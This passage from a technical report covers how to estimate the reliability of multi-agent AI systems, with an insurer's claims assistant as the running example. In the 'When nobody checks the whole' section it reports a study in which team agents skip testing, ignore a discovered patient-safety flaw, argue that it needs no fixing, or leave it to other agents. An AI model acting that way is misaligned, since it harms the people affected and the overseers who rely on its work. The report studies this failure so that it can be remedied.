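Even without failure rates, the maps can help identify which component caused a failure, a problem Nushi and colleagues met in their captioning system. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it using the records of a healthy run and a faulty run. Choosing agents by how much their output had changed found the disabled one 43% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 23%. A version of REPA that first subtracts the damage passed on by earlier agents found it 77% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

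In a further test, one or two agents were disabled and each method could restore one. Accuracy was about 17% with the faults, 31% after restoring the agent REPA chose, and 32% with no agents disabled. REPA needs a fault-free run on the same question for comparison, which an insurer would have for its test claims but not for a customer's new claim.

### Estimating the risk in a finished run

Ganguly and colleagues' interaction-effect method (October 2026) requires no injected errors and uses the record of a finished run to estimate the chance that each agent's answer is wrong.

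Earlier methods often treated an upstream error like a contamination, so that a riskier sender could never make the receiver look safer. That is wrong for a receiver that notices mistakes. Ganguly and colleagues instead estimate two effects for every message, one for the case in which the sender was right and one for the case in which it was wrong. A program estimates both effects from the text of the exchange, including the receiver's reply, after training on runs with known answers. Since nobody knows whether the sender was right in a new run, the method weights the two effects by the sender's own estimated risk r:

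receiver's log-odds of error = local score + (1 − r) · effect if sender right + r · effect if sender wrong

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of an error and the chance of no error. The local score reflects signs of uncertainty in the receiver's own answer. If a receiver has several senders, each sender has its own such pair of effects on it.

Suppose the receiver's local score is −2, or a 12% chance of error, and it has copied the sender's figure. Copying changes the score by −0.5 if the sender was right and by +2 if it was wrong. The receiver's risk then falls to about 10% if the sender's risk is 10%, and rises to 27% if the sender's risk is 60%. If the receiver had rejected the figure and worked out its own, the effects might have the opposite signs, and a riskier sender would then lower the receiver's estimated risk. The method works through the agents in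 order, so each estimate takes earlier agents into account.

The researchers tested teams of four agents on mathematics, medical and general questions, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They scored the method by how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong final answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score 0.5. In 46 of 54 comparisons on the mathematics and medical questions, it beat a version that read only the last agent's text. Across all the tests, it scored about 0.05 higher than that version on average. In teams where each agent reads only the previous agent's message, carrying risk along the whole chain raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655.

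These gains are modest, and so were the starting scores. On medical questions with the smallest model, most scores were close to 0.5. The method was better at recognising new mistakes by larger models. On medical questions that the previous agent had answered correctly, it scored 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.88 for the largest.

A designer can use REPA to compare workflows or choose where to put a safeguard, because the experimenters control which errors enter. The interaction-effect method can help decide which finished claims a person should check, and it covers errors that arise naturally, including wrong overrides. But its effects are statistical associations, so a large effect does not prove that a message caused the receiver's mistake. And even if the method ranks claims by risk well, claims with an estimated risk of 10% may be wrong more or less often than that.

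### Does central checking contain errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, several agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to the others) checks their outputs. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The study covers 260 configurations of nine models, five arrangements and six benchmarks, with the total computing budget matched between teams and single agents.

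The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, a planning test set in Minecraft, independent teams lowered the average success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial questions can be split into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, but the steps for crafting an item in Minecraft have to happen in order. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the blocks and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent. The messages between them took up budget that a single agent could have used for the task.

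#### What the amplification factor measures

The study reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often.

The factor measures the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues estimate it by analysing the tokens in the run records. They define a separate factor for failed tasks, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table shows that ratio calculated from their average success rates, which gives slightly lower values.

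| Arrangement | Average success | Amplification factor from records | Failure rate relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams rank last in both columns of ratios, which supports the view that some form of checking helps a team. But centralised teams had a much lower amplification factor than decentralised ones, yet a slightly lower success rate. Kim and colleagues also report that teams with checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents but did not complete more tasks on average. An insurer could not use a factor of 4.4 or 17.2 to convert a component's error rate into a system's.

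#### How much the model explains

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success rate from the AI model's general ability, the number of tools, the single-agent score and measures of coordination. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373).

Most of that comes from simple facts about the task and the model. A version with only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The amplification factor had no clear effect of its own once the other measures were included (p = 0.66), though its effect seemed to vary with the single-agent score. Each arrangement has the same value of the factor on every benchmark, so the data contain only five values of it.

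The model is more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting success rates. It correctly identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations. However, when the researchers tried it on three newer AI models, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best for all three, but centralised or decentralised teams did best.

The best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent is already good. The gains tended to disappear once the single agent succeeded on over about 45% of tasks. On a software-engineering benchmark where single agents averaged 52%, all four kinds of team did worse. This fits the two-agent formula, since a better first agent leaves the second fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

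### What a checker gains and costs

A checker only accepts or rejects, so its job is narrower than that of the second agent in the earlier calculation. Suppose the claims assistant gets 10% of settlements wrong, and the insurer adds a checker that rejects 80% of the wrong settlements but also 5% of the right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
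| Wrong settlements | 20 | 80 |
| Right settlements | 855 | 45 |

Of the 875 settlements the checker accepts, 2.3% are wrong, compared with 10% before checking. Whether the insurer's customers benefit as much depends on what happens to the 125 it rejects.

If human employees handle all the rejected claims correctly, only 20 customers in 1,000 get a wrong settlement. The employees have 125 claims to work through, 45 of which were right to begin with. If nobody handles the rejected claims, the insurer settles 855 correctly, 45 fewer than it would have without the checker.

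The assistant could also try the rejected claims again. If it got 10% of these wrong, as it does with claims in general, about 33 of the 1,000 settlements would end up wrong. But it has just got most of the rejected claims wrong. If its second attempt corrected only half of the wrong ones and made 5% of the right ones wrong, about 62 settlements would end up wrong. The same checker can therefore cut the assistant's error rate by four-fifths or by less than two-fifths, depending on how the rejected claims are handled.

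Letting the assistant resubmit until the checker accepts also gives errors more chances to get through. Suppose the assistant gets a certain claim wrong every time, and the checker has an independent 20% chance of missing the error on each try. The chance that the checker has accepted the claim is 20% after one try, 36% after two and 49% after three. An insurer can limit this risk by sending a claim to a person after one or two rejections.

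The same checker becomes less useful as the assistant improves. If 1% of settlements were wrong, the checker would catch 8 of the 10 errors in 1,000 claims but also reject about 50 correct settlements, so 86% of its rejections would be false alarms. If it rewrote every settlement it rejected, fixing the wrong ones but introducing errors into the correct ones, it would introduce more errors than it fixed once the assistant's error rate fell below 5.9%.

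The insurer has to measure how often the checker catches errors and how often it wrongly rejects correct settlements. It can measure the first with injected errors, but it needs correct settlements to measure the second. The injected errors should resemble the assistant's own, because a checker built on the same model may miss the mistakes that the assistant tends to make.

### When nobody checks the whole

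The calculation assumes that the checker looks at every settlement. In a team of agents, each may do its own part and leave responsibility for the whole to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) studied this with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and compared each team with a single agent on the same task.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test patients, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 with sepsis, which would cost about $1,445 per patient even if nobody else were treated. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to favour.

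Programs built by teams caught fewer cases than those built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender, and the safety score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A single agent's score was therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents would score, and a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

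#### Diffusion of responsibility

To find out why, the researchers had a language model check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it missed patients with sepsis, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested less often, discovered the problem less often and were less likely to fix it after discovering it. Some agents ignored the problem, argued that it did not need fixing or said that another agent should deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in an emergency may each leave helping to someone else.

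It is often sensible for an agent to keep to its assigned part, since rewriting other agents' work without permission can cause trouble. But a program made of eight separately finished modules can fail in ways that appear only when the whole program is run, like the maintenance assistant that retrieved a superseded procedure.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, discovering and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not control which runs included testing. On the news task, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Teams rarely noticed the misinformation in that task,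 and some agent discovered harm in only about 7% of team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

#### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the teams. Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably help, whether each programmer had a personal reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, or telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for that safety, did not reliably help either. A group chat helped some models and not others.

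The most reliable remedy combined two changes. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The manager also made one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to an ordinary team's score, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
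|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The two changes seem to work in different ways. On the sepsis task, teams with a safety lead tested the finished program and fixed it more often, which accounts for about three-quarters of the lead's effect. The document barely changed how often agents tested, but it probably made them more cautious when writing their own modules. A similar pair of changes, with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, also worked best for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals.

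These scores reflect both how well the agents worked and which goal they favoured, since a program that misses more patients also costs less. All the models also came from one company. Still, the sepsis result suggests that an insurer with a team of agents could make one of them responsible for running complete claims and let it change any part of the process. The insurer would have to test this on its own claims, because on the news task a safety lead without the document made almost no difference.

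## How can test results for components be combined into a defensible estimate for the system?

An insurer that can't run hundreds of complete claims after every change has to estimate the assistant's success rate from tests of its components. Whoever approves that estimate will want to know what it assumes about shared failures and how much test data supports it. There is no general theory for making such an estimate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists it as an open question when a system of agents is more reliable than its components and when it is less reliable.

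Two methods published in 2026 support narrower claims. The interval method gives each agent a range of failure probabilities and calculates a range for the system, with separate terms for shared failures and for a faulty vote. The joint-outcome method requires no assumption about how failures are related. It measures how often components succeed together and calculates the lowest system success rate that fits the measurements.

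### Giving each agent a range

Suppose an agent fails on 2 of 20 test claims. With so few claims, a Bayesian estimate of its failure probability depends heavily on the assessor's prior belief, which works like imaginary earlier tests added to the real ones. Two assessors with different priors will get different estimates, and possibly neither can justify their choice of prior.

HIP-LLM, the method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used to assess single models, calculates the estimate for a whole set of priors and reports the range. Suppose the assessor allows for one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes:

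estimated failure probability = (2 + imaginary failures) ÷ (20 + all imaginary tests)

The lowest estimate is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5%, and the highest is 5 ÷ 24, or 20.8%. With 20 failures in 200 claims, the same priors give estimates from 10.3% to 11.3%.

This range shows only how much the answer depends on the prior. It doesn't account for the chance that the test claims were unusually easy or hard. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which does account for this, runs from about 6% to 15% for 20 failures in 200 independent claims.

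HIP-LLM also shares information between related kinds of request. Python and C++ tasks, for example, have a common prior, so failures on one raise the estimated failure rate for the other. The fewer tests a kind has, the more its estimate depends on results from related kinds. The method treats distant fields, such as programming and law, as unrelated. It weights all the results by the operational profile.

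It can also estimate the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. As with the mix of straightforward and awkward claims, the average success rate is not enough to calculate this. An agent whose success rate is exactly 99% has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, but one whose rate is equally likely to be 98% or 100% has a 57% chance.

### From single agents to a vote

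In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues extend these ranges to systems of agents. An assessor groups requests of similar difficulty and uses HIP-LLM to get a range for each agent on each group. The assessor then lists which combinations of failures make the system fail, as in a structure function, and enters them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities.

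When three agents answer the same request and a voter returns the majority answer, the network gives, for each kind of request,

system failure probability = V + (1 − V) · J

V is the probability that the voter fails, and J is the probability that at least two agents fail. The system fails at least as often as the voter does, however good the agents are.

J depends on how often agents fail together. The method uses a common-cause fraction, which safety engineers call a beta factor. Let m be the failure probability of the most reliable agent, and g the fraction of it that comes from a cause shared by all three. The shared cause makes all three agents fail with probability

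s = g · m

When the shared cause is absent, an agent with overall failure probability f fails for reasons of its own with probability

(f − s) ÷ (1 − s)

The method treats these separate failures as independent. Suppose three retrieval services each miss the right clause on 5% of claims, and a tenth of those misses come from a shared cause. All three then fail together on 0.5% of claims, and each fails separately on about 4.5% of the rest. At least two fail on 1.1% of claims, compared with 0.7% if all failures were independent. If the voter also fails on 1% of claims, the system fails on 2.1%, and the voter causes nearly half of those failures.

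In the last step, the assessor weights the results by the operational profile, which can also be a range. If 20 of the last 98 claims were handwritten, the assessor can add two imaginary claims and count both as typed, then both as handwritten, which gives a handwritten share between 20% and 22%. The assessor does the whole calculation at both ends of the agents' ranges.

Earlier researchers used similar networks to track confidence during a single run. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026), Custers and Aslansefat studied a team of agents that builds actuarial risk models. They converted the probabilities a model assigned to the words it generated into a confidence estimate for each task, then combined the estimates in a network. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026), Donaldson, Walker and colleagues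 applied a similar method to a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that these networks give each stage a single value, assume that the combining rule never fails, and use a benchmark in place of an operational profile.

### Reading chemical hazards

Tunctürk and colleagues tried the interval method on a system that looks up the official hazards of chemicals. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, and another captures the page as images. A safety agent reads the images and returns a code for each listed hazard, such as "highly flammable liquid". The researchers wanted to know whether three safety agents voting would be more reliable than one.

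The researchers saved the pages of nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and gave each page ten times to each of three models. They excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained all of the agency's codes and no others. Two of the substances have one code and seven have several. The researchers assumed that 80% of future requests would be for substances with several codes.

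| | Failures, one code | Failures, several codes | Range of failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | | | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The upper end of the prediction, 0.062, is a weighted average of the failure rates for substances with several codes and substances with one. For substances with several codes, the upper ends of the three models' failure rates are 0.026, 0.129 and 0.437. If the models fail independently, at least two of them fail on 6.8% of requests. Gemini and Qwen fail together on 5.6%, so the main risk is that these two weaker models outvote GPT-5-mini. A voter that fails on 0.1% of requests raises the total to 6.9%. The total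 for substances with one code is 3.4%, and weighting the two totals by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 6.2%.

The shared prior is why the figure is as high as 3.4% even though no model ever failed on a substance with one code. Qwen's many failures on the other substances raise the upper end of its range for one-code substances to 13.7%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5-mini.

The predicted range for the vote's failure rate lies almost entirely above GPT-5-mini's range. Voting would protect a designer who might otherwise have chosen Qwen, but a designer who has seen these results has no reason to prefer the vote to GPT-5-mini alone. At the upper ends of the ranges, the vote is more likely than not to have failed at least once after 11 requests, and GPT-5-mini after 19. A vote of 15 models also did worse than the best single model in the Colombian law test, and Manrique and colleagues concluded that reliability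 has to come from better models or from giving them source documents.

#### What a faulty voter does

If the voter failed on 5% of requests, the system's predicted failure rate would be 8.3% to 10.8%. Gemini, the middle model, has a failure rate of 8.2% to 12.6% on its own, so the vote would lose nearly all its advantage over Gemini. If the voter failed on 10% of requests, the system's predicted failure rate would be 13.1% to 15.5%, which is worse than Gemini's.

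The vote failed once in the experiment, because of the combining rule. During a run on acetone, a server error left the system without Gemini's answer. The rule then required the two remaining models to agree on each code, so the system dropped a correct code that GPT-5-mini had found but Qwen had left out. The failure network doesn't include this fallback. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend testing the combining rule like any other component, including what it does when an agent is unavailable. They also suggest sending disagreements to a human reviewer, who would be included in the calculation as a component with their own failure probability.

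#### How far to trust the ranges

Ten runs on the same page are much less informative than runs on ten different pages. Qwen failed all ten runs on each of three substances, for a total of 30 failures, and Gemini's seven failures all came from one substance. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the predicted range widened to 0.048 to 0.407 for the vote and 0.004 to 0.335 for GPT-5-mini. These ranges overlap so much that the data can't establish whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is better.

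The predicted and measured ranges for the vote overlap, but both come from the same 267 calls. The overlap shows that the calculation is consistent with the data, but testing its predictions would require new substances. The measured result was also partly luck. If Gemini's and Qwen's failures were independent, both models would be expected to fail on a substance with several codes in about three runs. This never happened, because the one such substance that was difficult for Gemini was not among the three that were difficult for Qwen. If it had been, the vote would have failed at least seven times instead of once.

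An assessor who sets the common-cause fraction to its maximum of 1 has not calculated the worst case. Raising the fraction from 0 to 1 moves the upper end of the vote's estimated failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the fraction applies to the failures of the best model, GPT-5-mini, which hardly ever fails. The greater danger is that Gemini and Qwen fail together on requests that GPT-5-mini gets right, and the formula has no term for that. If Qwen failed on every request that Gemini got wrong, the vote would fail at least as often as Gemini alone, which fails on 8.2% to 12.6% of requests.

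The ranges also cover only the reading step. If the first agent opens the wrong page, all three safety agents read that page, and voting can't correct the error. A company that used the method in a live system would need another way to sort requests, because nobody knows how many codes a substance has until the system has looked it up. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest using a visible feature, such as molecular size.

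The method shows an assessor where more evidence would help. If the share of requests for substances with one code could be anything from 5% to 35%, instead of exactly 20%, the range for the vote widens from 2.6 percentage points to 3.8. Most of that width comes from the agents' test results, so testing more substances would narrow the range more than studying how people use the system.

### Two copies of one model

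Assessors can measure how often agents fail together by testing them on the same requests. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, using 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second. The missions came from six generators of retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a transaction limit. A program, not a model, checked whether each agent had met its requirements.

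The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on ministral-8b from the same company in another 6,000, and on Google's gemma-3-12b-it in the rest. The last column of the table gives the share of missions on which both agents failed, out of those on which at least one failed.

| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Joint share of failures |
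|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Another model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Another model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

When both agents were copies of one model, they both failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 missions on which at least one failed. A second copy would therefore have succeeded on very few of the missions that the first one failed.

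Ministral-8b, the partner from the same company, is a weaker model that failed alone on 757 missions. This lowers its joint share in the last column and makes it look like a more independent partner than the model from a different company. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also calculate an odds ratio, which divides the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded. The ratio is about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 for two models from the same company and 107 for models from different companies.

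Changing the model therefore weakened the link between failures, and did so again in smaller tests with three agents and with two agents working side by side. Choosing the new model from a different company made no consistent further difference, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that it would. They tested only one substitute of each kind, so the result is weak evidence about companies in general. They disclose that they chose to rely on the odds ratio after seeing the data.

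Part of the overlap could come from the handover, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. The handover can't explain all of it, since agents that worked separately on the same mission also failed together far more often than independence predicts. Shared difficulty probably matters too, since even models from different companies failed together 2.4 times as often as independence predicts. A limit of 160 tokens per reply may have made some tasks harder for all the models. Under that limit, a model from Meta returned no text on 1,352 of 2,000 missions.

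The main experiment used mid-sized open models that failed on more than a third of missions. In a smaller test, the first agent was the stronger Grok 4.5, which failed on only 1.7% of 1,901 missions, and the second was mistral-small-24b, which failed on 5.9%. Both failed on 33 missions, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. So even rare failures can coincide, although the handover between the agents may explain much of the overlap in this test.

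### What a joint count adds

The results for the two copies of mistral-small-24b show how much separate tests leave open.

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 3,582 | 52 |
| First agent fails | 189 | 2,177 |

The first agent succeeded on 3,634 missions and the second on 3,771. From these scores alone, an assessor could conclude only that both agents succeeded on the same missions between 1,405 and 3,634 times, by the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The product rule gives an estimate of 2,284. The true count is 3,582, close to the maximum, so a system that needs both agents succeeds on 59.7% of missions instead of the 38.1% predicted by the product rule.

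The same table is unfavorable for a system that needs only one agent to succeed. Both agents could have failed together on anywhere from 0 to 2,229 missions, and the product rule gives 879. They actually failed together on 2,177, close to the maximum.

If we count joint successes, the only error left in the estimate is sampling error. From these 6,000 missions, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate a floor of 58.2% for the rate at which both agents succeed, meaning that the true rate is at least 58.2%, with at least 95% confidence.

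Counting how often both components succeed together covers the whole of a two-component system. In a larger system, an assessor may know how often each pair of components succeeds together and still not know how often all the components do.

### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

Suppose three components each succeed on 60% of requests, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. A common way to estimate how often all three succeed is to fit a Gaussian copula. This statistical model assumes that a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the request, follows a bell curve and affects all the components' chances of success. For these rates, the estimate is 39.2% of requests.

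Bhardwaj and colleagues found a different pattern of failures with exactly the same single and pair rates. The table shows both patterns for 1,000 requests, with rounded figures.

| | Gaussian copula | Other pattern with the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 392 | 330 |
| Exactly two succeed | 219 | 404 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 185 | 0 |
| None succeeds | 204 | 265 |

No analysis of single and pair rates can distinguish these two patterns. If the second is correct, the fitted model overestimates the success rate of a series by 6.2 percentage points, and more data of the same kind won't reduce the error.

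A cautious assessor reports a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate itself, and more data shrinks the safety margin between the two. With 250 requests, the bound is typically about 5 points below 39.2%, so by chance it sometimes falls below the true rate of 33.0%. With 2,000 requests, it is typically less than 2 points below 39.2% and almost never falls as low as the true rate.

Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. Their lower bound should have been at or below the true rate in 95% of trials. It was in 36% of trials with 250 missions, 7% with 500, 3% with 1,000 and 1% with 2,000. When the simulated failures did follow the Gaussian copula, the bound was at or below the true rate in 94% to 96% of trials.

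They chose the second pattern because it gives the lowest success rate that fits the data, so a fitted model would usually have a smaller error than this. But real models can also depart far from such a pattern. In Chen's open-ended tests, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations predicted.

### A floor that needs no model

The joint-outcome method considers every pattern of successes and failures that fits the measurements and reports the worst one. With three components, counting gives the smallest possible number of requests on which all three succeed. Out of 1,000 requests, the first component succeeds on 600. The second also succeeds on 465 of those 600, and the third succeeds on 465 of them, though not necessarily the same 465. The two groups add up to 930, which is 330 more than 600, so at least 330 requests must be in both groups, and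 all three components succeed on those.

The floor is therefore 33.0%, no matter how the failures are related. The single and pair rates cannot give a higher floor, because the second pattern in the table has exactly this success rate. The single rates alone would give a floor of zero.

For larger systems, a computer does the same job with a linear program, a standard method for finding the lowest or highest value of a sum under given limits. The unknowns are the probabilities of each pattern of success and failure (16 patterns for four components). They can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must reproduce the measured rates. The program finds the probabilities that make it least likely that all the components succeed.

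The measured rates have sampling errors, so the program uses a confidence interval for each one. Bhardwaj and colleagues make these intervals wide enough that, with at least 95% probability, every interval contains its true rate. When they all do, the true pattern is among those the program allows, so the system's true success rate can't be below the program's minimum.

They applied the method to four copies of mistral-small-24b that worked on the same 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them.

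| Measured rates | Possible success rate if the measurements were exact | Floor, allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Single components and pairs (10 rates) | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Single components, pairs and triples (14 rates) | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

Adding the four triple rates raised the floor by 16.6 percentage points without any new missions. Both floors are still far below the observed rate because they are calculated as if every sampling error went in the worst direction. In the three-component example, the floor is two pair rates minus a single rate, so an unfavourable error of 3 points in each of the three rates would lower the floor by 9 points.

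Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't need the program for their own data, because they had run all four agents on every mission and could count the 382 on which all four succeeded. That count gives an ordinary 95% lower bound of about 50%, well above 41.2%. They recommend using the direct count whenever the complete system has run. The program is useful when an assessor has tested components in overlapping groups but never all together. For example, an insurer might have separate records of the document reader working with the retrieval service and of the retrieval service working with the writing model. The floor then applies to the complete assistant only if it receives the same mix of requests and its components behave as they did in the smaller groups.

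Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate floors only for the case where all components succeed, but the same program can also calculate a floor for a vote. In the three-component example, at least two components succeed on 61.1% of requests under the Gaussian copula and on 73.5% under the other pattern, even though that pattern is the worst for a series. Across all the patterns that fit, a perfect vote succeeds on between 46.5% and 73.5% of requests. One component alone succeeds on 60%, so the pair rates can't determine whether this vote would help. Measuring how often all three succeed would settle the question.

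### Watching results as they come in

An ordinary confidence bound assumes that testers fixed the number of tests in advance. A team that checks its results every day and stops when they look good has many chances to be fooled by a lucky streak. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt a betting-based method whose bound stays valid no matter when testers stop.

Suppose an insurer wants to show that its assistant settles more than 80% of claims correctly. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that each settlement will be right, at odds that would be fair if the chance were exactly 80%. If the gambler stakes half the money each time, it grows by 12.5% after each success and halves after each failure. If the chance of success never rises above 80%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The insurer can therefore issue a certificate as soon as the gambler has $20. That takes 26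 successes if there are no failures, and about six more successes for each failure.

The method uses results from the complete system and needs no assumption about how its components' failures are related. In 8,000 simulated series with a true success rate of exactly 80%, at most 4.7% ever reached the threshold with any of the six stakes tried.

The certificate shows only that the chance of success was above 80% at some point. In one test, the software issued a certificate and kept it through 340 failures in a row. This is correct, because later failures don't change what the earlier results showed, but an insurer needs a separate check to detect when an update has made the assistant worse.

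### Which method fits which system?

| | Interval method | Joint-outcome method |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Each agent's results on each kind of request | Results of groups of components on the same requests |
| What the assessor must supply | Failure logic, operational profile, voter failure probability, common-cause fraction | Requests that follow the operational profile |
| Shared failures | Set by assumption | Measured, with the worst case for whatever remains unknown |
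| Result | A range of estimates | A floor with at least 95% confidence |
| Sampling error | Not included in the range | Included in the floor |

The interval method is easier to keep up to date. If a supplier changes one model, the insurer can retest that model and rerun the calculation, although the old common-cause fraction may no longer be right. A floor from joint outcomes applies only to the model versions, mix of requests and arrangement that the insurer tested, so changing one model would require new joint tests.

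The joint-outcome method can also handle only a limited number of components, because each extra one doubles the number of patterns. Four components have 16 patterns, and 20 have more than a million. An assessor could split a large system into groups and combine their floors, but this would lower the result by an amount nobody has measured. In the experiments, ordinary code merged the agents' results. If a language model merged them instead, its failures might coincide with the agents', and the assessor would have to include it as another component.

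Independent tests of both methods would be valuable because the interval method has only one small case study, and the joint-outcome paper's first author works for Qualixar, which develops the software for the certificates. However, the joint-outcome researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and released their analysis code.

The four-part claims assistant needs neither method. The separate rates of its components already give a floor of 88.9%, or about 84% after allowing for sampling error in tests of 1,000 claims each. If the insurer instead ran 1,000 complete claims and found 107 wrong settlements, the floor would be about 87.5%. Relying on component tests therefore lowers the floor by 3 to 4 points, but it lets the insurer retest only the component that changed, provided that the others still receive the same kind of input. If a system had so many components that their separate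 rates gave a floor of zero, the insurer would have to test components together or run complete claims.

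## What can be claimed when some components are hidden?

Any calculation from component tests starts with a list of the components, but the insurer may not have a complete one. Its scanner may contain a learned model, and its suppliers may not say which models they run.

### Four kinds of hidden component

Manufacturers sometimes build a learned module into a device, as in the robot-hand controller that Karlapalem describes. The insurer's scanner might use one to sharpen blurred text. The insurer can test the scanner as a single component and put its success rate into the product rule, but doesn't know when the module fails. If the module replaces faint digits with likely ones, a test on clean receipts will miss the problem, and the testers have no reason to add faint ones. The insurer also can't tell whether another component contains the same module and makes the same mistakes.

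The insurer can measure the success rate of a supplier's online service on any given day. But the supplier may update the model without notice or send some requests to a cheaper one, so the estimate relies on a rate that may change.

A single trained network might take a photographed receipt and return the payment. It has to read the amount, apply the policy and do the arithmetic, but it produces no intermediate result that testers can score, so the estimate has neither component rates nor a structure function. Testers could ask the network to do each job separately, but it may do those jobs differently when it goes straight to the payment. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) call black-box learned components "the opposite of composable abstractions" and conclude that safety methods based on dividing a system into parts don't directly apply to them. However, they suggest describing such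 components from the outside, for example by recording how often a pedestrian detector is right or wrong and how far off its position estimates are.

Sometimes the assessor knows every component but not the connections that form between them while the system runs. Suppose one agent writes in a shared memory that a builder's invoices include tax. If the note is wrong, every agent that reads it may miscalculate that builder's claims for months. The structure function then depends on what the agents have written, and failures on separate claims are no longer independent.

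### A gap that the component scores can't explain

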